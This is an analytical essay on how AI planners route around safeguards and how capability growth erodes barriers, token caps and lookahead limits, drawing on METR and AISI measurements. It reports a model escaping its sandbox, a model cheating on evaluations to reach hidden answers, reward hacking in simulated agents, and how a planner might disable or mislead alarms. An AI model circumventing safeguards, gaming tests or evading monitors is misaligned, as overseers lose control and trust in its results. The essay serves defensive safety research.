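Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and penalize that, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize all the drugs on the official list, and it tries to invent a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying people to do it, then advertising. After each correction it seems to behave well until its options expand again. Eventually it becomes capable enough to stop the programmers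 from editing its goal, and it finds a way of altering people's brains that none of the penalties covers.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns penalties in an AI's goal, but it applies to barriers too. Closing the shortest path around a safeguard adds only the difference in length between that path and the next shortest. If a hundred separate paths each take three steps, closing ninety-nine leaves a three-step path open. Closing the ninety-nine may still help against a planner that considers only a few candidate plans, unless the planner responds to each refusal by generating more plans of the same kind.

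Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem is likely to recur:

- The planner selects actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a close neighbour of the blocked plan would also score well.
- The domain is too complicated for the developers to list all those neighbours. In noughts and crosses they could check every square, but they can't do that in the real world.
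- The AI lacks an exact definition of what the developers value. A chess program has one, since the rules say which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play.

Safeguards for software agents probably do better on the third condition than the happiness example does. "No data leaves this machine" is far easier to specify than human wellbeing, though it is not perfectly precise. The first two conditions hold for most capable agents in most real computer systems.

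Arbital suggests listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not do. A planner restricted to a list of approved actions can't switch to a similar action that nobody thought to forbid. It can still exploit a flaw in whatever enforces the list, or combine approved actions into a harmful sequence. It also can't do useful things that the developers forgot to approve.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this but drew a different lesson. He thought that any design that maximizes an explicit goal minus a few improvised penalties is so obviously unworkable that sensible developers won't build it. In the discussion that followed, the disagreement turned out to be about whether advanced agents will search a rich space of options for the best one at all. Yudkowsky's side expected that even agents trained on approval would end up doing so.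 OpenAI's long-running model seems to behave more as they expected, at least when an agent's task rewards success.

### Time to notice

The best defence of layers against this objection is that they only have to delay the planner until someone notices, not stop it for good. Suppose each barrier has a 20 percent chance of raising an alarm when the planner gets past it, independently of the others. The planner would get past three barriers unnoticed 51 percent of the time, past five 33 percent of the time, and past ten 11 percent of the time. In this example, extra barriers reduce the planner's chance of going unnoticed even if they only add to its search.

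The most dangerous path is now the one where the planner is most likely to get through unnoticed, which may not be the shortest. If a path has a single barrier that raises the alarm 60 percent of the time, the planner gets through unnoticed 40 percent of the time, less often than on the path with three poorly watched barriers. If a barrier raises the alarm with probability a, developers can give it a length of −ln(1 − a). The lengths along a path then add up to the negative logarithm of the planner's chance of getting through unnoticed, so the methods for finding and lengthening shortest paths still apply.

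An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. If five barriers each hold the planner for ten minutes, and the only alarm goes off as the planner gets past the third, overseers have twenty minutes to respond. If it goes off as the planner gets past the first, they have forty. Overseers who need thirty minutes would arrive in time only in the second case, because only the barriers after the alarm give them time to respond. Automatic responses help because they don't have to wait for a person. The session monitor OpenAI added, for example, can pause the work on its own.

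Detection also lets developers find a path they didn't know about and close it before another planner uses it. The programmers in Arbital's story do this successfully for several rounds. It fails once the AI can prevent the correction, and Arbital notes that it would also fail if the AI hid its plans. The argument from delay therefore depends on alarms that the planner can't switch off or mislead. These alarms should run on separate machines, with separate credentials, and preferably work on a different principle from the barriers they watch, because anything that defeated both would remove the delay and the warning together.

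## How the margin shrinks as capability grows

A developer who lengthens the shortest circumvention path gains time, but planners keep improving, so the gain eventually runs out. How soon it runs out depends on how fast planners improve and on how much harder a circumvention becomes as it gets longer.

### How long an extra step lasts

Suppose the planner would have to examine W plans to find the easiest circumvention and can currently afford to examine C. If C doubles every T months, the planner catches up in

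T × log₂(W / C)

months. In a blind search with b options at each step, k extra steps multiply W by bᵏ and therefore buy

k × log₂(b) × T

months. With b = 10 and T = 6, one extra step lasts about 20 months. The six months are only an illustration, and the result changes in proportion to T.

Learned guidance greatly reduces how much search each additional step requires. A planner that assigns probability p to each correct step needs roughly as much search as an unguided planner choosing among 1/p options at each step, so its effective branching factor is 1/p.

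| Probability of each right step | Effective branching factor | One extra step lasts (T = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 3.5 months |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | under a month |

These figures are too optimistic because they treat the branching factor as fixed, when better guidance lowers it at every step of the path. Suppose a circumvention takes twelve steps with ten options each, and the planner can examine a million sequences, enough for six steps. If the branching factor stayed at ten, the planner should need about ten years to cover the other six. If training cuts the effective branching factor to 5, the whole path needs only about 240 million sequences, and the planner can cover it in four years. If training cuts it to 3, the path needs about 530,000 sequences, fewer than the planner can already examine.

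### Working time instead of steps

Developers rarely know the branching factor of a real system. They have better data on its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual method, in which AI agents attempt over a hundred software tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a curve relating their success to the time human experts need.

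If the easiest circumvention would take a skilled person L hours, and the planner's 50% horizon is H hours and doubles every D months, the planner will reach an even chance of success per attempt in D × log₂(L / H) months. If L is 40 and H is 12, the horizon must double 1.7 times, which takes about seven months if it doubles every four months.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Parity would be a year away if the true figure were 5 hours, while the model would already have passed it if the figure were 66.

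The doubling time is uncertain too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 207 days, which would lengthen the seven months to almost twelve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, which would shorten them to five. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on 80% horizons since late 2024.

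METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models properly, and in May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, seven months after Opus 4.6 came out, so the forecast in the example would have been about right, though that may be partly luck because the estimates are so noisy.

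The pace of capability growth may also change. A METR report on Anthropic, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the seven-month margin would last three and a half months.

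Ramez Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He says that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI are much shorter than on METR's tasks, and that they grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR also reported a gap in its own update. Models kept improving on tasks with automatically checkable answers, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

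Escaping a sandbox is closer to the checkable kind of task, because the planner can usually tell whether it has succeeded. The ability to circumvent safeguards may therefore follow the faster trend even if useful research follows the slower one. Avoiding detection is harder for the planner to check, because it gets no signal when a good monitor detects it.

Tasks also don't get harder for AI systems at an even rate as the time they take people increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A safeguard that lengthens a circumvention from 3 to 30 minutes of human work therefore adds much less protection than one that lengthens it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time by ten.

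### Rare successes come first

Parity is a poor warning sign, because a planner may need to succeed only once. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with task length. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time, so its chance of completing a task of L hours is

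0.5^(L / H).

The 50% horizon H is then a half-life, so the chance of success halves with each additional H of task length. A planner with a 12-hour horizon is still seven months short of parity, but its chance of completing the 40-hour circumvention is already about one in ten (0.5^(40/12)).

In this model, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. A planner with a 12-hour half-life can therefore do only ten-minute jobs with 99% reliability, but it will complete an 80-hour circumvention once in a hundred attempts. Its users need it to be reliable, whereas one success may be enough to defeat a safeguard. By the time a system is reliable on jobs of a given length, it has long been able to complete much longer ones occasionally.

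Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had found a failure rate that falls as the task proceeds, with success close to

0.5^((L / H)^0.6).

This lowers the agent's chance of success on short tasks and raises it on long ones. For the 40-hour circumvention, the chance rises from 10 to 24 percent. The type of curve METR uses gives a similar result. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons. The chance is 1 / (1 + L / H), or 23 percent, if the ratio is a quarter, and 28 percent if it is a sixth.

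The curves are fairly close at 40 hours but differ where success is much rarer. The table shows how many months before parity the planner reaches each success rate if its horizon doubles every four months. The last column assumes the ratio of a quarter.

| Success rate per attempt | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 18 | 27 |
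| 1 in 1,000 | 13 | 22 | 40 |
| 1 in a million | 17 | 29 | 80 |

With a constant failure rate, a circumvention's chance of success rises from one in a million to one in two in less than a year and a half. On METR's type of curve, the same rise takes more than six years. A developer would prefer the slower rise if somebody were watching for the first successes. If nobody were watching, the developer would prefer the faster one, because it leaves less time for rare successes to happen unnoticed.

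METR's data can't show which curve is right so far from the middle. Ord notes that METR's type of curve and the one with the falling failure rate fit about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Six runs per task are also far too few to detect a one-in-a-thousand success.

### Retries and longer paths

If each attempt at the 40-hour circumvention had an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give the planner a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the 10 percent is an average over many tasks of that length. It could also mean that the planner always succeeds at one such task in ten and never at the other nine, in which case retries wouldn't help.

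METR's results lie between these extremes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, analyzes this agreement between runs in METR's data. For a typical leading model in the newer data, two runs of a task both succeed about as often as one run succeeds at a task 1.4 times as long. On METR's type of curve, one attempt at the 40-hour circumvention succeeds 23 percent of the time, and two attempts both succeed 17 percent of the time. At least one of the two therefore succeeds 2 × 23 − 17 = 29 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if the attempts were independent.

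A second attempt at the same barrier thus adds about a third as much to the chance of getting through as it would if attempts were independent. That helps a developer whose many agents all face the same safeguard, but it also makes moving to a better model more dangerous. If one model fails at a circumvention every time, its successor might succeed almost every time, with no period of occasional successes in between.

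Zhao mainly questions whether the failure rate falls during a task, as Ord now believes. Suppose some tasks have a high failure rate per minute and others a low one, and both rates are constant. As the required length increases, a larger share of successes comes from the tasks with the low rate, so the average failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's can't rule out even a failure rate that *rises* within each task.

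How the failure rate changes during a task affects how much a developer gains by doubling the length of a circumvention. With a constant failure rate, going from 40 to 80 hours cuts the planner's chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent. If Ord's later curve applied to each individual circumvention, that chance would drop only from 24 to 11 percent. If the failure rate rises during the task, doubling the length helps more than it does with a constant rate.

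The evidence leans slightly towards a rising failure rate. In METR's older data, Zhao's analysis of repeated runs rejects a falling or constant average rate for all five leading models, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and it disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating failure rate, with performance collapsing within as few as sixteen steps when agents direct themselves. To settle the question, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths, as Zhao suggests.

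### A simulated network with 32 steps

AISI has directly measured progress along one long path. Its test environment, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
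| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The figures at 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and those at 100 million come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

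At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, models gained 8.1 steps in eighteen months, or about one every 2.2 months. That is faster than the one step every 3.5 months calculated earlier for a branching factor of 1.5. However, AISI's steps are stages of an attack, which differ in difficulty and can each take many actions. The best run before Mythos Preview completed 22 steps, but these covered only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to 20 hours.

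Someone who extended this trend in a straight line from February 2026 would have expected a model to complete all 32 steps about four years later. Mythos Preview completed them in April, with ten times the tokens. The forecast failed partly because it assumed the token budget would stay the same.

These results measure what models can do when someone tells them to attack and gives them access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A closely monitored system would be harder to break into, and AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could do it. Still, requiring 32 steps is no longer enough to reliably stop an attack, at least when the planner has a large budget.

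### What a token cap buys

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have kept them all from finishing.

AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks suggest roughly how long such protection might last. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14, or 2.8 doublings. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, cutting the budget by a factor of 20 would set the planner back by about 13 months. This figure is rough, partly because the 14-hour horizon exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours.

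The advantage of a low cap may also change with time. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, and that over the past year horizons grew about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower budget would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. If this pattern continues, the advantage of keeping the cap over lifting it will grow, though even the capped planner will keep improving.

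Testing a model with a small budget and then using it with a large one also becomes more dangerous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a low score can result from too small a budget rather than a lack of ability.

A planner's success also depends on how it can divide its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on questions that a model can answer from scratch and least on tasks in a persistent environment, such as a computer system that the agent gradually changes. Circumventing a safeguard is usually a task in a persistent environment, so a token limit on each session may hold back a planner even if many copies are running, provided the copies can't share their progress.

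### Gradual progress and sudden success

A planner's success rate on a whole path can rise fairly suddenly even if it improves steadily at each step. If it gets each of 32 steps right 90 percent of the time, independently, it completes all of them in 3 percent of runs. At 95 percent per step, it completes them all in 19 percent of runs, and at 98 percent, in 52 percent. Someone who measured only full completions would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. Counting completed steps gives an earlier warning, as AISI's averages did for The Last Ones.

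Partial progress provides no warning when the planner discovers an entirely new kind of plan. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use the ramps to get in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which was possible because the simulation let agents move a box while standing on it. This flaw had been usable from the start, even though no agent had used it in hundreds of millions of games.

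Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt looked for such changes systematically in 2022. They gave agents slightly wrong rewards in several simulated tasks and varied how capable the agents were, for instance by using larger networks. More capable agents often earned more of the measured reward while doing worse at the real task, and sometimes the change came abruptly at a particular level of capability. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, agents with smaller networks merged normally, but those with larger networks kept cars off the motorway, which let the traffic already on it go faster. Nobody could have predicted this change from the trend in performance below the threshold.

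These were small agents trained for single tasks, so their thresholds don't carry over to language models, but large jumps do occur between successive language models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI systems, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the two versions of Mythos Preview differed considerably, and AISI warns that such jumps don't always require a new model. Developers would have to repeat their tests for each new version or keep a buffer large enough to cover the difference.

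METR ran into a related problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June 2026. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. It exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, for example to get at hidden answers. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. METR adds that the prompts used in a test can also affect how often a model cheats.

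Cheating of this kind also weakens the assumption that circumventions take longer than honest plans. Solving a 16-hour task honestly takes about 16 hours of skilled work, but finding the hidden answer may take far less, and a longer task doesn't make the answer harder to find. As developers give planners longer tasks, the honest plan gets longer while the shortest circumvention may stay the same length. Beyond some task length, a limit long enough for the honest plan is also long enough for the circumvention, even if the planner has not become better at circumventing safeguards.

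## What a limited planner can no longer do

A limit on search also rules out useful work. The proposal's third premise is that the tasks people want done lie within the limit. For a single job, a usable limit exists only if

search needed for the job ≤ limit < search needed for the easiest circumvention.

Setting one limit for many jobs is harder, because the most demanding job must take less search than the easiest way around a safeguard on any of them. No single limit works for the camera robot, because its second job takes fifteen moves and getting around the safeguard on its first job takes only eleven.

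### How much work a safe limit costs

The table sorts 100 imaginary jobs by the number of steps in the honest plan. It also gives two scenarios for the length of the easiest circumvention on the same jobs.

| Steps | Honest plan | Easiest circumvention, little overlap | Easiest circumvention, more overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 21–40 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 41–80 | 7 | 10 | 30 |
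| Over 80 | 3 | 90 | 50 |

With little overlap, a limit of 40 steps puts every circumvention out of the planner's reach, but the planner can no longer do 10 of the jobs. With more overlap, the developer has to lower the limit to 10 steps to achieve this, and the planner can no longer do 50 of them. A limit of 20 steps would rule out 25 jobs and leave a circumvention within reach on 5 jobs.

In both versions, at least half of the circumventions take more than 80 steps, while half of the jobs take 10 or fewer. The loss depends on the length of the few shortest circumventions and on how many jobs are longer than those, so knowing that circumventions are usually much longer than honest plans isn't enough to estimate the loss.

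Counting jobs may also understate the loss, since long jobs are probably worth more. Suppose a job's value is proportional to its length, and the typical lengths in the five rows are 5, 15, 30, 60 and 120 steps. The limit of 40 then loses 10 percent of the jobs but 42 percent of the value, and the limit of 10 loses 50 percent of the jobs but 87 percent of the value.

### Rewards just past the lookahead

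*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) works out how much a cap on lookahead can hurt a planner's performance in the worst case. The paper's planner adds up the rewards it could collect in the next k steps, ignores any later rewards, and takes the action with the highest total. A fixed score breaks ties.

The proof uses a chain of forks. At each fork the planner chooses between two paths, both k + 1 steps long, and neither pays anything for the first k steps. On the last step, one path pays the maximum reward R and the other pays nothing. Both then lead to the next fork. From the fork, the planner sees only zeros in either direction, and the fixed score happens to favour the worthless path. It therefore takes the worthless path every time and earns nothing, while a planner with full foresight earns

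R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

over H steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. In a job of 101 steps, a planner with a lookahead of 4 can miss 20 rewards, and one with a lookahead of 9 can miss 10.

These figures come from a different chain for each lookahead. On the chain built for a lookahead of 4, a planner that looks 5 steps ahead collects all 20 rewards. Tightening a cap can therefore cause a sudden loss of reward when the cap drops below the depth that a particular job needs. The loss also depends on the planner being unable to switch paths after the fork. If it could switch, it would lose little by waiting until the reward was within its lookahead.

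The same result holds if the reward comes from getting around a safeguard. A cap that excludes such a reward five steps after a fork also excludes a legitimate reward at the same point.

Comparing more plans at once doesn't make up for looking less far ahead. Wang and colleagues also consider beam search, in which the planner keeps only the B partial plans that look best so far at each step. For any B, there is an environment where B + 1 worthless first moves look better than the right one, so the planner drops the right one immediately.

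To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers had language models answer questions by following links between facts in a database. Some questions required several links, and a link that looked relevant could lead away from the answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
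| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The share of correct answers is an average for one set of complex questions, and the other columns combine several sets. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates three steps ahead by default, uses the outcomes to revise its rating of the first step, and plans again after every move. In five of six comparisons, a small Llama model using FLARE did better than GPT-4o choosing one step at a time, and in the sixth they practically tied. A tight cap on lookahead could therefore cancel much of the benefit of using a larger model.

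These are older models, however, and each question came with a part of the database guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. Newer models that consider consequences in their written reasoning may be less prone to such traps. Training can also partly replace lookahead. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, a basic agent succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 percent with only partial lookahead. A cap on lookahead would do less to lower such an agent's performance or to restrain it.

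### A goal five steps away

Shortening the objective can keep a planner from reaching even a nearby goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The planner starts at 0 and tries to keep its total penalty low. At each step, whether it moves or stays, it receives a penalty one greater than the number of its current position, until it reaches the goal at 5. Walking to the goal adds up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 adds 1 per step forever.

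With a discount factor γ, the discounted cost of staying is 1/(1 − γ), and that of walking is 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. For γ = 0.9, that is 10 for staying and about 11.4 for walking, so the planner never leaves. It leaves only if γ is above about 0.916, a discount horizon of about 12 steps, even though the goal is only five steps away. Similarly, a software agent with a steep discount might restart a faulty program every day and never begin the week of work that would fix it.

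Georgiev and colleagues regard discounting as a mathematical convenience that is dangerous in robotics, and prefer objectives based on what the robot actually uses, such as time or energy. But when discounting is used for safety, its purpose is to make the planner ignore some distant benefits, so a developer who removes it has to find another way to do that.

### One system, two results

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than n. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as n to the power 1 + δ, where δ is a fixed number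 above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof, and Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

This same model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. As OpenAI notes, the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. In the training contest, the useful work and the circumvention occurred in the same job. A half-hour cap would have stopped the sandbox escape, but it would also have made a model built for long efforts much less useful.

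A planner restricted to approaches that most experts find promising could also easily have missed the proof. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, and the proof applies advanced ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question about geometry. Similarly, an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn AlphaGo's 37th move.

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of compute. A developer choosing a compute budget would also want to know how often the models escaped the sandbox at each amount. A budget would be useful if the models usually found the proof within it and almost never escaped. Without both sets of measurements, nobody can tell whether such a budget exists.

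### Which uses a cap would interrupt

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 68 percent of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Their developers generally limited the number of steps because they valued reliability more than autonomy. In 16 of 20 detailed case studies, the agent followed a workflow its developers had fixed in advance.

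Running times are also usually short. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. At the January peak, a 45-minute cap would have cut short only about one turn in a thousand.

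A cap would affect some of the most ambitious jobs, and demand for large jobs is growing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of OpenAI's agent Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. This measures the size of the task, and the agent may finish it much faster. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, so a cap on tokens would probably affect research heavily.

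Research also needs long runs. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each chose a question and wrote a paper without research advice from a person. They worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft, so a one-hour cap would have interrupted all five.

After an interruption, a person can look at the work and let the agent continue, so a cap may take up human attention rather than end the job. With a one-hour cap, the longest of those five runs would have needed 11 checks before the first draft. That may be reasonable for one important project, but not for thousands of routine ones. Anthropic's own staff seem to have moved toward fewer checks. Between August and December 2025, they went from 5.4 interventions per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

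### When looking less far ahead helps

A shorter horizon sometimes improves performance, in which case the limit costs nothing. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, explain this by dividing the planner's loss into two parts,

loss ≤ bias + variance.

The bias is the performance the planner would lose by looking less far ahead, even with a perfect model of its environment. The variance is the performance it loses because its model is inaccurate. A longer horizon reduces the bias but often increases the variance, because errors in the model accumulate.

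Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short horizon has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, while a long one has no bias but a variance of 6. The short horizon is better, with a loss of at most 4 instead of 6. More data might cut the two variances to 0.2 and 1. The long horizon would then be better, with a loss of at most 1 instead of 3.2. Jiang and colleagues put mathematical bounds on this trade-off in 2015. Lefebvre and Durand derive new bounds that account for the structure of the environment, such as how much the planner's actions can change what happens next. If the actions don't affect what happens next, as with a recommendation that has no effect on later ones, a planner that considers only the immediate reward loses nothing.

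A planner also has less to gain from looking far ahead when it can only partly observe its situation, because its choices appear to matter less. If two states look identical to the planner, and one is worth 10 and the other 0, it can only treat both as worth some average, such as 5, so it sees no difference between an action that leads to one and an action that leads to the other. Lefebvre and Durand prove that partial observation never increases the measured influence of actions on what comes next. Partial observation can also make situations look more alike in value, provided the planner's policy still works well in the real states.

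Shorter sessions sometimes also help current agents stay productive. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes coding agents that ran for tens of hours. After a few hours they became less active and often fell into idle loops, and restarting them every hour helped. The agents saved notes in files that survived each restart, so the restarts shortened the sessions without limiting the whole job. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve.

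These benefits shrink as a planner gets to know its environment. The developer may then come under pressure to lift the cap just when the planner is more likely to find a way around the safeguards.

### Harm beyond the horizon

A planner that can't look far ahead also can't foresee the harm it will cause beyond that point. Chess programs have a version of this problem, which the computer scientist and chess champion Hans Berliner described in 1973 and called the horizon effect. Suppose a program looks six moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the sixth. By giving up a pawn, it can force the opponent to spend two moves elsewhere, which delays the loss of the bishop to the eighth move. The program now finds only a lost pawn, which it scores as better than a lost bishop. Two moves later, the bishop's loss is again within six moves, so the program gives up another pawn.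 It ends up losing the bishop and two pawns instead of the bishop alone.

People who plan a week at a time can get into the same trouble with debt. If the rent is due on Friday, a one-month loan at 15 percent interest covers it and costs nothing that week. When the loan falls due, they can pay it off with a second loan. After four months, a debt of 500 dollars has grown to about 875.

An AI agent that has run out of disk space might delete old backups. If it looks only an hour ahead, it doesn't consider that someone may need them next month, so it won't warn anyone. An agent that looks months ahead, but whose objective covers only the next hour, might foresee the problem and still have no reason to avoid it. But an overseer could ask this agent what will happen next month and penalize the deletion based on its answer, though the agent might not gain anything by answering honestly. Shortening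 the objective therefore keeps a source of warnings that limiting lookahead removes.

Many harms that people want AI systems to avoid are far in the future. Carlsmith gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse to help build a bomb, even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People can anticipate some of these harms themselves by judging a system's proposals before acting on them, but the less the system can foresee, the more harms they have to anticipate without its help. A tight limit on planning may therefore reduce deliberate circumvention but increase accidents, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely each is in the job at hand.

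### Whether short-sighted systems are enough for safety research

A planning limit that ruled out safety research would be especially harmful if AI systems are meant to help make later systems safe. Carlsmith thinks much of this research doesn't require long-term goals. An AI system can write papers, run short experiments, look for bugs in code or test a system's security, and people can judge the results fairly soon with help from other AI systems.

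Carlsmith argues that this can work even for long projects that people couldn't plan themselves. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes one step at a time and cares only about the immediate reward for each proposal. If the person can recognize good steps, the system's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the billion dollars. The system has to think about next year to do this, but it gains nothing from what happens then. The argument assumes that the system can't seize control of the rewards, and that good steps are easier to recognize than to come up with.

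If the person judges the AI's proposals badly, Carlsmith expects proposals that look good but don't work, rather than plans for the AI to take over. That failure would be fairly harmless in business but could be serious in safety research, where a convincing but wrong result might lead developers to trust a dangerous system.

Carlsmith accepts four possible objections as fair:

- The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Yudkowsky's example is building steerable nanotechnology.
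- Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to make it care only about the short term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-sighted system into a dangerous long-term planner.
- Systems trained directly on long-term goals may simply work better, so developers may prefer them.

The last objection may be the most important in practice, because companies want results such as high profits a year from now. Carlsmith thinks people may well train systems with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't need them.

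Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about the research itself. He thinks that preventing disaster will take a large, far-reaching act that stops others from building a dangerous AI. According to others' summaries of his position, such an act inherently requires long-term planning, and a short-sighted system can't solve that kind of problem. Evan Hubinger agrees that the task is far-sighted but thinks a short-sighted system could solve it. He suggests training a system to give the answer that a large group of people would reach after extensive consultation. The system might reason about the distant future to work out that answer, but its only aim would be to match the group's answer, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for later gain.

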